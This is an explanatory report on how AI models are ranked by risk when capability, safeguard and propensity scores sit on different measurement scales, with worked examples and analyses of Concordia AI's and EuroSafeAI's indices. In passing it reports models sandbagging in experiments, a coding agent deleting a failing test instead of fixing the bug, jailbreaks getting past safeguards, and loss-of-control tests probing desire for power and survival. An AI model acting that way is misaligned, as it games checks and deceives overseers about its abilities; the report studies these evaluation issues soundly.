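# Ranking AI models by risk when capabilities and safeguards are measured on different scales

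## What a risk ranking has to combine, and why the scale matters

A risk ranking orders AI models by how much harm each could do or help its users do. Most of the models people want to rank are general-purpose systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. The harms include cyberattacks, biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control over AI systems. Government institutes and independent testers compare models this way, as do companies when they make release decisions.

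The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. No test measures that combination directly. Evaluators measure what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and who can use it and how. They usually report capability as the percentage of tasks solved, and safeguards as a refusal rate or the dollars an attacker must spend. They often don't put a number on the conditions of use.

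Different scales make models hard to rank when the measures disagree. Suppose one model is better than another at the tasks a malicious user would want done, but also refuses them more often. Which model is riskier depends on how much extra refusal offsets the extra ability, and there is no agreed way to convert one into the other. The answer can even depend on seemingly minor choices, such as whether the evaluator writes a success rate as a percentage or as odds.

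### The ingredients

A capability score records how well a model does tasks that matter for a given harm. For example, a model that finds 30 of 50 software flaws planted by testers scores 60%. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University calls such metrics proxies for the risk under study, because a test may show that a model can supply a piece of information without showing how easily an attacker could have found it elsewhere. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers have little guidance on how to use test results in a wider model of risk.

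The score also depends on elicitation, the effort an evaluator puts into drawing out a model's full ability. A model that solves 40% of tasks at the first attempt might solve 60% with ten attempts and better tools, and this difference is called the elicitation gap. Ziosi and colleagues point out that evaluators may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts and weaker tools than later users will have. In experiments, models have also underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A capability score is therefore safer to read as a lower bound on the model's ability.

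A safeguard is anything that stops a model's capability being used for harm, such as trained refusal, input and output filters, monitoring, or access limits. A safeguard score measures how well these work. If a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, its refusal rate is 90% and its compliance rate is 10%. These rates may be quite different when testers try jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards.

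Deployment context covers who can use the model, with what tools, at what volume and under what oversight. A model might be available only to two hundred vetted hospital staff through a logged interface, or it might be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, run it without the developer's filters and retrain it. The same ability poses more risk in an open-weight model, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) sets the danger threshold for these models at a lower level of capability.

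Propensity is how often a model behaves in a certain way when it can but isn't forced to. If, in 3 runs out of 100, a coding agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug, its propensity for that shortcut is 3%. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to examine propensities as well as capabilities, and CSET gives the tendency to hallucinate as an example of a propensity.

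Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. If anyone can already download a model that writes convincing phishing emails, a second, equally capable model adds little risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) credits the concept to Kapoor and colleagues (2024). Marginal risk is awkward for ranking because the first of two identical models to be released has the larger marginal risk. It can also hide a trend, and Bengio and colleagues warn that small increments add up over successive releases even when each looks acceptable. If ten releases each multiply the chance of some harm by 1.1, together they multiply it by about 2.6.

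Developers try to weigh all this together. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company policy that considers refusal rates, robustness to jailbreaks, the likelihood and consequences of misuse, the scope of the deployment, and what other public models offer. The quoted policy gives no formula for trading one factor against another.

### Kinds of scale

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from psychology. In the 1930s, a British scientific committee spent seven years debating whether anyone can measure human sensation and failed to agree. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by which changes to the numbers leave a scale as good as before.

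On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values has meaning. The classic example is the hardness scale for minerals, but letter grades and risk levels such as "low" and "high" are also ordinal. Any other numbers that keep the same order would serve equally well, so strictly speaking it makes sense to take the median of ordinal values but not the mean.

On an interval scale, differences also have meaning, but the zero is a convention. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, and one converts between them by multiplying by a constant and adding another. This conversion changes ratios. The same two days can read 80 and 40 degrees in Fahrenheit and 26.67 and 4.44 in Celsius, so the warmer day is not "twice as hot" as the other. Ratio scales, such as length, weight or money, have a true zero, and only the unit can be chosen. If one attack costs $2,000 and another $1,000, the first costs twice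 as much in any currency.

Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, useful and legitimate information in the use of index numbers*, give the modern form of the test. A statement is meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same when each scale in it is changed, independently of the others, in any way its type allows. A meaningful statement can still be false. For example, "I weigh a thousand times what I did last year" passes the test because it is false in both pounds and kilograms.

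A capability score is a ratio scale with a true zero when it counts tasks solved, but a much weaker scale when it measures danger. The tasks that raise a score from 40% to 60% may be easy ones that any student could do, while those that raise it from 80% to 100% may be the few that hold attackers back. Unless someone ties the tasks to harm, the evaluator knows only that a higher score means more danger, not how much more.

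Statisticians have objected to Stevens for decades, but their objections bear mostly on what an analyst may compute while exploring data. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) summarises his rule as using only statistics that stay the same under every legitimate representation of the data. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who apply his scale types have ignored early criticisms and later progress in data analysis. Stevens himself conceded that averages his rule forbids often lead to fruitful results, and he saw no good purpose in outlawing them. I.Q. researchers and exam boards routinely average ordinal scores. A published claim that one model is riskier than another needs a stricter standard, because if an equally legitimate rescaling reverses the ranking, the ranking came from the choice of scale.

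### One pair of models, two orders

Model A is more capable than Model B. It solves 80% of a set of dangerous tasks, while B solves 40%. But B has weaker safeguards and complies with 30% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for A.

Multiplying the two figures is a natural way to combine them, since a model helps an attacker only if it both agrees to the task and succeeds at it. The result is 8% for A (80% times 10%) and 12% for B (40% times 30%), so B is 50% riskier. If agreeing and succeeding are independent, each product is the share of harmful requests that end in a working result.

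We can also express the capability results as odds, meaning tasks solved divided by tasks failed. A's odds are 80 to 20, or 4, and B's are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by the same compliance rates gives 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, so A now comes out twice as risky as B on the same data.

B complies three times as often as A, so A ranks as riskier only if it is more than three times as capable. A is twice as capable in percentages but six times as capable in odds, so switching from percentages to odds moves A above B in the risk ranking.

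Test designers routinely use odds because percentages crowd together near the top. A model that goes from 98% to 99% has halved its failures and roughly doubled its odds of success. For ranking risk, though, the right scale depends on how the harm comes about. Suppose an attack needs ten separate steps, each as hard as a test task, and all must succeed. A model with A's ability succeeds with probability 0.8 to the tenth power, about 11%, and one with B's ability succeeds about once in ten thousand tries. A is then far riskier, even though B complies three times as often. Suppose instead that the attacker needs only one success and has ten independent tries. Both models are then nearly certain to succeed if they comply, so ability hardly matters and B is about three times as risky. Each case is plausible for some harms, and choosing a scale amounts to assuming one of them, usually without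 saying so.

### Which combinations hold up

Economists had the same problem when they tried to combine several kinds of pollution into one number. Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which formulas give a ranking that does not depend on the choice of scale. Their results apply directly to AI risk rankings, and simple versions of the proofs fit into a few lines.

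When A leads on one measure and B on the other, a weighted sum can rank either model as riskier, depending on the unit chosen for each measure. If both measures are percentages and are added together, A scores 90 and B scores 70, so A is riskier. If compliance is counted per thousand requests instead of per hundred, A scores 180 and B scores 340, so B is riskier. The order can change because multiplying a measure by a constant has the same effect as changing its weight. Agreeing on the weights therefore does not help unless the units are fixed too.

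A product does better, because changing a unit multiplies both models' products by the same constant and leaves their order unchanged. But the order can change when the zero moves. Subtracting a baseline c from both capability scores makes A's product (80 − c) × 10 and B's (40 − c) × 30. With c at 0, B is riskier, at 1,200 against 800. At c = 20 the two tie at 600, and at c = 30 A is riskier, at 500 against 300. Anyone who thinks in terms of marginal risk moves the zero in this way. If people with a search engine already solve 30% of the tasks, A adds 50 points and B adds 10, so A ranks as riskier.

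When only the order of scores has meaning on each measure, a ranking rule cannot trade one measure off against the other. Suppose model A has the higher capability and model B the higher compliance, and a rule that may use only that pattern ranks A above B. An order-preserving change can turn capability scores of 80 and 40 into 41 and 40, and compliance rates of 10 and 30 into 1 and 99, but the rule must still rank A first. Even the smallest lead in capability therefore outweighs the largest lead in compliance, and compliance only breaks ties. If the rule had ranked B first, compliance would take priority in the same way.

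The rule also can't call all such pairs equal. A third model that solves 60% and complies with 5% would tie with B, and B would tie with A. The third model should then tie with A, but A is worse on both counts.

The argument also covers interval scales, because changing the unit and zero can turn any two scores into any other two in the same order. In *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, a survey of the 2004 results, Welsch calls the ordering that remains in this case dictatorial, meaning that one measure decides it and the others have no effect. Mixing scale types does not avoid the problem. He finds that a temperature, which has a conventional zero, and a quantity of pollutant, which has a true zero, cannot be combined into a single meaningful index, although some water-quality indices combine them. An evaluator who wants to combine a capability index that has an arbitrary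 zero with an attack cost in dollars faces the same problem.

Welsch's example uses Dutch figures for 1980 and 1985. Sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The plain average of the two figures fell from 258 to 255. Converting phosphorus to the amount of nitrogen with the same effect multiplies its figures by ten, and the average then rose from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two figures' product, fell with either unit.

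The table applies different rules to models A and B. Larger numbers mean more risk, and only the numbers within a row are comparable.

| Rule | How the scores enter | A | B | Riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Both as percentages | 8% | 12% | B |
| Product | Capability as odds | 0.40 | 0.20 | A |
| Product | Both as odds | 0.44 | 0.29 | A |
| Product | Capability above a 30% baseline | 5% | 3% | A |
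| Product | Ten steps, all must succeed | 1.1% | 0.003% | A |
| Product | Ten tries, one must succeed | 10% | 30% | B |
| Sum | Both as percentages | 90 | 70 | A |
| Sum | Compliance per thousand requests | 180 | 340 | B |

When the conditions for a meaningful index are not met, Welsch suggests computing many indices and reporting how often each answer comes up. Here A is riskier in five rows and B in three. This count is only as informative as the choice of rows, and a different author would have chosen different ones.

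The product also doesn't determine how much weight each measure should get. Weights are applied as exponents, and squaring capability before multiplying makes A the riskier model even in percentages (64,000 against 48,000). A model that complied with none of 100 test requests gets a risk of zero, however capable it is, even though 100 refusals are poor evidence of how it will respond to the next thousand requests.

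Normalising, which means first putting every measure on a scale from 0 to 1, only makes the choice of scale less visible, although many index builders hope it will avoid the problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which subtracts a lower reference score and divides by the distance between the lower and upper references. Its developers raised the upper reference as stronger models arrived, and they note that aggregate scores are directly comparable only when they use the same references.

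Another way to avoid the problem of different scales is to discard the scores and combine ranks. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) points out that ranks ignore how far apart the models are. A more fundamental problem is that no rule for merging rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every possible case, as the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. One condition is that no single ranking dictates the result, and another is that the order of two options does not depend on a third.

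*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examined how often this problem occurs in practice, using language-model test results on 57 academic subjects with measures of accuracy, speed and answer length. The paper compared each pair of models by counting each measure as one vote. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. Such cycles appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects. Averaging ranks avoids the cycles, but adding one more model then reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects.

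Their main point, though, is that the problem disappears if the measures line up suitably, for instance if the models can be arranged along a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they lie from it on either side. This held for every subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that they tried. These rates can't be assumed to hold for risk measures, since accuracy and speed are a different kind of pair from capability and refusal, but the same check would work there and takes little effort.

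The choice of formula also changes rankings on real leaderboards. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) took eight submissions that appear on two coding benchmarks, kept their outputs fixed, and applied one benchmark's scoring rule to the other's results. Eleven of the 28 head-to-head comparisons differed from the official ranking of the benchmark that supplied the rule.

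Welsch first gives the one clean solution, which is to combine the measurements using a scientifically established exchange rate. A kiloton of phosphorus over-fertilises water about as much as ten kilotons of nitrogen, so the two can be added with phosphorus weighted ten times as heavily. A change of units only requires changing the weights to match. For AI models, the common unit would be expected harm, which is the damage of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes.

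### Dominance

Some models can be ranked without deciding how much of one measure offsets another. One model dominates another if it is at least as risky on every measure and riskier on at least one. A model C that solves 85% of the tasks and complies with 35% of requests dominates both A and B. The result is the same whether scores are expressed as percentages, odds or letter grades, because dominance depends only on the order of the models on each measure. The evaluator still has to choose the right measures and measure them well enough. On a test of 100 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points, so a narrow lead is weak evidence of a real difference.

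Dominance leaves most pairs of models unranked. Suppose there are k independent measures without ties, and either model in a pair is equally likely to look riskier on each one. One model dominates the other only if it looks riskier on all k measures. The probability that either model dominates is 2/2^k, or 2^(1 − k), which is a half for two measures, a quarter for three and 1 in 16 for five. Ten models make 45 pairs, so with five independent measures dominance would rank about three of them.

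Real measures are rarely independent. Scores on different capability tests tend to rise together, which lets dominance rank more pairs. But capability and weak safeguards may well be negatively correlated, if developers put their best protections on their strongest models, and dominance would then rank fewer pairs. For two normally distributed measures, dominance ranks two pairs in three when the correlation is 0.5 and one in three when it is −0.5. It can't rank A and B, and it probably can't rank many of the pairs that people most want to compare.

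### Why people rank models anyway

Testing costs money, so evaluators have to decide where to spend it. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends weighing what an evaluation can reveal against the burden it imposes, given the current estimate of the model's risk. If no estimate exists, evaluators can use rough indicators, such as the training data or the likely number of users, and start with inexpensive tests that may be enough to rule out elevated risk. A rough ranking is enough for these decisions because a mistake wastes some effort or causes a delay until the next round of tests, provided that the model has not yet been released to users.

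A ministry buying one model for its staff has to choose even when neither candidate dominates. Unlike someone ranking models for the whole world, it knows its own deployment context. If its staff never send harmful requests but do give the model sensitive files, then compliance with harmful requests matters little to it and propensities matter a lot. Two buyers with different uses may therefore rightly rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

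Regulators need to know which models warrant stricter duties. Many company policies already use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. The European code leaves the format of a risk estimate open. Ziosi and colleagues report that a developer may give a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix of probability against impact, or a probability distribution. A "moderate" from one company and a 2% chance of some stated damage from another can both comply, but they cannot be ranked against each other. Ziosi and colleagues add that established risk-management standards call for comparable scales but do not insist on a single value. They also warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and suggest false precision, particularly across different kinds of harm or when money depends on the result.

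A ranking also serves the public, who cannot read fifty test reports. In *Indikatoren der Umweltqualität*, a short account for general readers, Ebert and Welsch (2003) argue for indices on similar grounds. Outsiders should be able to check whether environmental policy works, and for that they need to know whether environmental quality has improved or worsened overall. Such indices had already been used to rank more than a hundred countries. Ebert and Welsch thought many of them methodologically unsound, and held that an index can serve accountability only if the direction of change it shows is robust. The same requirement applies to the composite indices that some organisations now publish for AI models, each a single number computed from several measures.

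## Two composite indices: Concordia AI and EuroSafeAI

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025. The platform covers models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and gives each model a Risk Index in each of four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In September 2026 the research group EuroSafeAI followed with a Systemic Risk Index for 18 models. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) explains how that index works.

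Both groups combine a model's capabilities and behaviour into one number. Concordia publishes a finished index, while EuroSafeAI lets readers of its dashboard choose how much weight to give capability.

### Concordia's Risk Index

In each domain, Concordia runs one group of tests to produce a Capability Score and another to produce a Safety Score. The Risk Index rises with capability and falls with safety. The cyber capability tests include a multiple-choice quiz on attack knowledge and a set of hacking puzzles. To measure safety, Concordia checks how often models refuse harmful questions about biology and chemistry, and how well they resist 31 jailbreak methods. For loss of control, it tests honesty, reasoning that a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions.

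The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found record-high indices in all four domains. Indices for the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout. Those for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early and then declined in every domain except loss of control, where those for Grok models rose sharply.

The Safety Score depends a good deal on which tests go into it. Concordia used two tests of refusal in biology, SciKnowEval and SOSBench-Bio. On SciKnowEval, 40% of models refused more than 80% of harmful prompts. Only 15% did on SOSBench-Bio, where 35% of models refused less than 20%. A developer could look careful or careless depending on how much each test counts, even before safety is combined with capability.

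### What a 31% rise means

Over the year, the maximum Risk Index rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biological risks, 17% in chemical risks and 50% in loss of control. The maximum is the highest index any model had reached so far, so it can never fall, and one careless release can set it for a whole domain. It is relevant to the risk from attackers who pick whichever model suits them best, but it is a poor guide to the typical model or to the models most people use.

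A percentage rise is also meaningful only if the scale has a true zero. Suppose the record score went from 40 to 52.4, a rise of 31%. If the designers had added 20 points to every score, the same two models would get 60 and 72.4, and the rise would be 21%. If they had subtracted 20 points, the rise would be 62%. Neither change would affect the order of the models. For the same reason, the figures for loss of control and chemical risks don't show that one danger grew three times as fast as the other.

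If the index estimated the share of harmful requests that end in a working result, a 31% rise would mean 31% more successes from the same number of requests. To estimate that share, the test tasks would have to resemble real attacks in kind and difficulty, and multiple-choice questions do not resemble them.

Concordia's cyber results show how much the choice of scale matters. The table gives the best score on each of three capability tests at the start and end of the year, and the growth as a percentage and as odds.

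| Test | Best score, start | Best score, end | Rise in score | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber (attack knowledge) | 68.9 | 88.0 | 28% | 3.3 |
| CyberSecEval 2 (exploiting flaws) | 55.4 | 91.7 | 66% | 8.9 |
| CyBench (hacking puzzles) | 25.0 | 40.0 | 60% | 2.0 |

Models' progress on the hacking puzzles is about twice their progress on the knowledge quiz when measured as percentage growth, but smaller when measured in odds. The quiz has four options per question, so a model that guesses would score about 25. Counting only the points above 25 raises the quiz's growth from 28% to 44%. Models became better at cyberattack tasks on all three tests, and this conclusion doesn't depend on percentage growth.

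Concordia AI has since continued the series. In May 2026 its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July. Less than four weeks later, in August, it announced that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

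The severalfold rise shows a sharp acceleration from the earlier increases of 17% to 50% only if the same tests and formula produced both sets of figures. Models did improve quickly in 2026, but if version 2.0 changed the tests or the formula, Concordia would have to score the 2025 models with it to separate the change in the models from the change in the index. The May finding is easier to interpret because it concerns only the direction in which safety changed.

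### The Risk Pareto Frontier

Concordia also publishes a Risk Pareto Frontier, which compares models without a formula. A model is on the frontier if no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. A model off the frontier is therefore less risky than at least one other model on both scores, which is the dominance relation from the previous section.

The table shows four invented models and three ways of computing a risk index. Each index multiplies capability by the safety gap, which is 100 minus the Safety Score, expressed as a fraction.

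| Model | Capability | Safety | Plain product | Capability as odds | Safety gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 80 | 18 | **1.8** | 3.6 |
| Q | 80 | 60 | **32** | 1.6 | 12.8 |
| R | 70 | 65 | 24.5 | 0.8 | 8.6 |
| T | 30 | 20 | 24 | 0.3 | **19.2** |

P, Q and T each rank as the riskiest model under one of the formulas. R never does, because Q is both more capable and less safe, and so scores higher than R on any index that rises with capability and falls with safety. Only models on the frontier can rank first on such an index and, apart from ties, each of them does so on at least one. Choosing a formula therefore means choosing which frontier model to rank as the riskiest.

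The same reasoning applies to the low indices of the GPT and Claude families. Like them, P has high capability and strong safeguards. It ranks as the least risky of the four under the plain product, but the riskiest when capability is expressed as odds.

A model can be on the frontier without being dangerous. The most capable model is always there, however good its safeguards, and so is the model with the lowest Safety Score, even if it has little capability. The frontier also depends on the weights used within the two scores. If Concordia had given SOSBench-Bio more weight, some models would have moved on or off the frontier.

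Concordia found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored far higher on capability than other models and about the same on safety. As a group, they are therefore riskier under any sensible formula for combining the two scores. They also make up most of the frontier.

Neither the index nor the frontier accounts for who can use a model. A 2025 risk framework by Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory includes this by considering the deployment environment and the source of the threat as well as the model's capability.

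### How EuroSafeAI tests models

EuroSafeAI's index uses 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks. EuroSafeAI sorted them into the four systemic risks in the European Union's code of practice: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A higher score means a safer model, and each score gets one of fifteen letter grades from F− to A+.

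Each model first answers the items as published, but these answers don't count towards the score because the model may have seen the items in training. The score comes from two later stages. In one, the model answers four variations on each item that should leave the harmful request unchanged. In the other, the request appears inside a simulated deployment, with a role for the model, background documents, a conversation history and some pressure to finish the task. Another AI model, Hermes 4 70B, writes the simulations and some of the variations.

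The simulations change the results considerably. On the original questions, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Flash scores 81.2, slightly above the 79.9 of OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. In the simulated deployments, Qwen drops to 64.3 and Sol rises to 88.1. Among the 18 models, 20 of the 153 possible pairs change order in the simulations. Twelve of those 20 include Qwen 3.7 Flash or Google's Gemma 4 31B, and both models would look better on a leaderboard that used only the published questions.

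Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, independently grade responses on benchmarks that lack fixed answers or a mechanical scoring rule. Emmerson and colleagues compared them with two human raters using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The humans agreed with each other at 0.82, and the AI judges agreed with the human raters at 0.78 and 0.79. This is reassuring, but the human check covered only about 95 responses, just five of them on loss of control. The judges also come from the two companies that top the ranking, so a larger human sample would be useful.

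The team also asked a human rater whether the altered requests still tested the same harm. The rater judged that 80 of 96 did. The share was lowest for manipulation, at 16 of 24, and only half of the reworded manipulation requests still tested the same harm. Some of the variation in those scores may therefore come from changes in the question.

### The capability slider

The score so far measures only behaviour. To bring in capability, EuroSafeAI combines the safety score *s* with a general capability score *c*:

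score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

This is a weighted geometric mean of safety and "incapability", and the reader sets the weight *w* with a slider. At w = 0 only safety counts, and at w = 1 only capability does. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, in effect uses w = 0. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the CAIS dashboard has a separate Risk Index based on six tests of high-risk behaviour, and the model with the lowest score counts as the safest.

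Suppose model X has a safety score of 88 and a capability score of 60, while model Y has 60 and 30. At w = 0, X is clearly safer, at 88 against 60. At w = 0.5, X scores the square root of 88 × 40, which is 59, and Y scores the square root of 60 × 70, which is 65. Y is now safer. The two tie at

w = ln(88/60) / [ln(88/60) + ln(70/40)] = 0.383 / (0.383 + 0.560) ≈ 0.41

The logarithms are of the ratios between the two models' scores. X scores 1.47 times as high as Y on safety, and Y scores 1.75 times as high as X on "incapability". The larger a model's advantage on one measure, the more weight the other measure needs to cancel it.

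The ranking also depends on the 100 in the formula. With a ceiling of 80 instead, the incapability scores fall from 40 and 70 to 20 and 50. Y's score is then 2.5 times X's, up from 1.75 times, and the weight at which the two models tie falls to 0.29. With the slider at 0.35, X ranks as safer if the ceiling is 100, but Y does if it is 80.

There is no strong reason to prefer 100. The capability score comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which covers agentic work, coding, general knowledge and scientific reasoning. According to Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, the best model's score on that index rose from 5 in early 2023 to 53.4. That progress roughly halved incapability, from 95 to about 47. EuroSafeAI's safety scores vary much more. When each item counts at its lowest score, the best model scores about 4.5 times as high as the worst. Safety therefore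 influences the ranking more than capability does, even with the slider in the middle.

A new edition of the capability index could also reorder the models, even if the models themselves stayed the same. If harder questions halved both capability scores, X would have 30 and Y 15, and the weight at which they tie would rise from 0.41 to 0.66. EuroSafeAI uses version 4.3 of the index, so anyone quoting a result with the slider above zero should give the version as well as the weight.

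Another problem with using a general index is that the same *c* enters both the cyber score and the CBRN score, although a model can be excellent at code and mediocre at biology. EuroSafeAI runs WMDP, a quiz on weapons-related knowledge, and displays the results but leaves them out of the grade. That is reasonable for a score of behaviour, since a model can know a fact without giving it to an attacker. For the capability term, though, a test of dangerous knowledge seems more relevant than a measure of general intelligence.

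EuroSafeAI's formula also combines its two parts in an unusual way, because a model needs both good behaviour and low capability to score well. Misuse normally requires a model that is both willing and able to help, so a model that lacks either should pose little risk. Yet a model that agrees to everything and can do nothing (s = 0, c = 0) scores zero, the riskiest possible rating, at every setting below w = 1. A model that never helps with harm still loses points for being capable whenever w is above zero.

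This can reverse a ranking. In the previous section, Model A solved 80% of tasks with a 10% compliance rate, Model B solved 40% with a 30% compliance rate, and multiplying ability by compliance made B riskier. With safety set to 100 minus the compliance rate, EuroSafeAI's formula gives A a score of 42 and B a score of 65 at w = 0.5, so A is riskier. A is riskier at any w above 0.19.

Penalising capability in this way is defensible because safeguards fail, and a more capable model does more damage when they do. A person who distrusts all safety scores has reason to set the slider high. But the formula doesn't include an estimate of how likely the safeguards are to fail, and without one nobody can tell whether 0.2 or 0.6 is the better setting.

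For a single pair of models, it is more informative to publish the weight at which their order switches. Readers who are told that "X is safer unless capability gets more than 41% of the weight" can judge how close that is to the weight they would choose. If one model is both better behaved and less capable, it ranks as safer at every weight.

### Weights inside the safety score

The slider controls only one of the index's many weights. The published figures show that a developer's overall score is the plain average of its four category scores, and that each category score is the plain average of its graded tests. Because the categories contain very different numbers of tests, a test in a small category affects the overall score more than a test in a large one.

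Loss of control is measured by one benchmark, a questionnaire with fixed answers about the model's desire for power, resources and survival, and about its loyalty to humans or to other AI systems. That questionnaire therefore makes up 25% of the overall score. CBRN has two graded tests worth 12.5% each, cyber offence has three worth about 8% each, and manipulation has eleven worth about 2% each. A model's answers about its desires are weak evidence of how it would act, yet the questionnaire has eleven times the weight of a test in which the model must accept or decline a request to persuade someone for an unethical purpose.

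The published snapshot gives these scores, which match the stricter worst-case method explained below.

| Developer | Overall | CBRN | Cyber | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 73.5 | 85.7 | 73.3 | 75.4 | 59.8 |
| OpenAI | 67.5 | 82.4 | 67.9 | 64.4 | 55.4 |
| xAI | 59.6 | 65.4 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 |
| Z.ai | 59.3 | 62.8 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 48.1 |
| Google | 50.9 | 60.9 | 52.3 | 52.9 | 37.4 |
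| Alibaba | 48.3 | 53.6 | 47.8 | 52.9 | 39.1 |
| Meta | 33.9 | 37.5 | 34.3 | 32.5 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek | 31.6 | 29.2 | 23.5 | 38.8 | 35.0 |
| Mistral | 17.9 | 9.4 | 10.2 | 25.2 | 26.7 |

xAI is ahead of the Chinese developer Z.ai by 0.3 points. Raising the weight of loss of control from 25% to 30%, and reducing the other three equally, puts Z.ai ahead. So does giving all seventeen graded tests the same weight, which produces 53.1 for Z.ai and 50.6 for xAI. But that second change, which is a drastic one, reverses no other pair of developers.

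Most of this ranking doesn't depend on the category weights. The nine developers form 36 pairs, and in 31 of them one developer scores at least as well in every category and better in at least one. If the four categories were independent, we would expect this in only four or five pairs. The weights can change the order only in the other five pairs: OpenAI and xAI, OpenAI and Z.ai, xAI and Z.ai, Google and Alibaba, and Meta and DeepSeek. On these tests, Anthropic's models behave better than Mistral's whatever the weights. These comparisons don't account for capability, which involves harder trade-offs.

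Category averages can also hide large differences between tests. Google's 60.9 for CBRN is the average of 97.2 on one set of harmful requests and 24.6 on another, whose requests are specific enough to be operationally useful. An attacker would care about the weaker result. Anthropic leads in every category, but Google beats it on the first of those tests, 97.2 to 94.4.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSight*, found more uneven results using a test suite from Shanghai AI Laboratory. No model came first in every category of severe risk, and Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the top-ranking models, came last on manipulation. An average across categories hides such a failure, which may be the one a particular user most needs to know about.

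### Average and worst case

EuroSafeAI scores a model's answers in two ways. The average score gives equal weight to the varied requests and the simulated deployments. The worst-case score averages the model's lowest result on each item across all versions. A model that refuses a request four times and helps once gets most of the credit under the average score and none under the worst-case score.

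Every model scores lower this way, by between 14.8 and 36.6 points. The table shows three pairs whose order changes.

| Model | Varied requests | Simulated deployments | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 80.3 | 64.3 | 72.3 | 49.3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 78.3 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 58.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.8 | 75.0 | 77.4 | 59.3 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 79.3 | 88.1 | 83.7 | 65.4 |
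| gpt-oss-120b | 83.4 | 83.7 | 83.5 | 65.9 |

Meta's small Llama model and Qwen 3.7 Flash are practically tied on average, but Qwen is more than 13 points ahead in the worst case because its failures tend to recur on the same items. Assuming every answer is a simple pass or fail, Llama's worst-case score would be about 72 if it always failed on the same items, and about 20 if its failures fell at random across the five versions of each item. Its actual score of 36 is closer to the random case, so whether Llama helps with a given request depends heavily on which version of the request it receives. On the same assumptions, Qwen's limits are 64 and 27, and its actual score of 49 is closer to the upper one.

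GLM 5.2 and Grok 4.5 also change places, with GLM ahead by 2.3 points on average and Grok ahead by 1.3 in the worst case. With 1,188 pass-or-fail items, a score near 80 has a standard error of about 1.2 points even before accounting for the unequal weights, so neither lead is strong evidence of a real difference.

Ranking the 18 models by worst-case score instead of average score reverses only 5 of the 153 pairs, and in each of those the two models' averages were within 2.5 points of each other. The order is therefore fairly robust to this choice, more so than to the choice between published questions and simulated deployments. The letter grades are less robust. They are consistent with fifteen bands of equal width, under which both Claude models on the list get an A for their average score and a B for their worst case.

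Which method is better depends on the user. An attacker can rephrase a request until one version works, so the worst case better reflects the risk of deliberate misuse. For an organisation whose staff mean no harm and send each request once, the average better indicates how often something will go wrong.

Worst-case scoring also has drawbacks. Adding more versions of each item can lower the score but never raise it, so scores from two indices with different numbers of versions aren't comparable. It also magnifies grading errors. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of good answers at random, a perfect model loses 5 points under average scoring and about 23 under worst-case scoring, because one wrong grade among an item's five versions is enough to fail the item. And if a rewrite accidentally makes a request harmless, a helpful answer to that version could count as the model's worst result.

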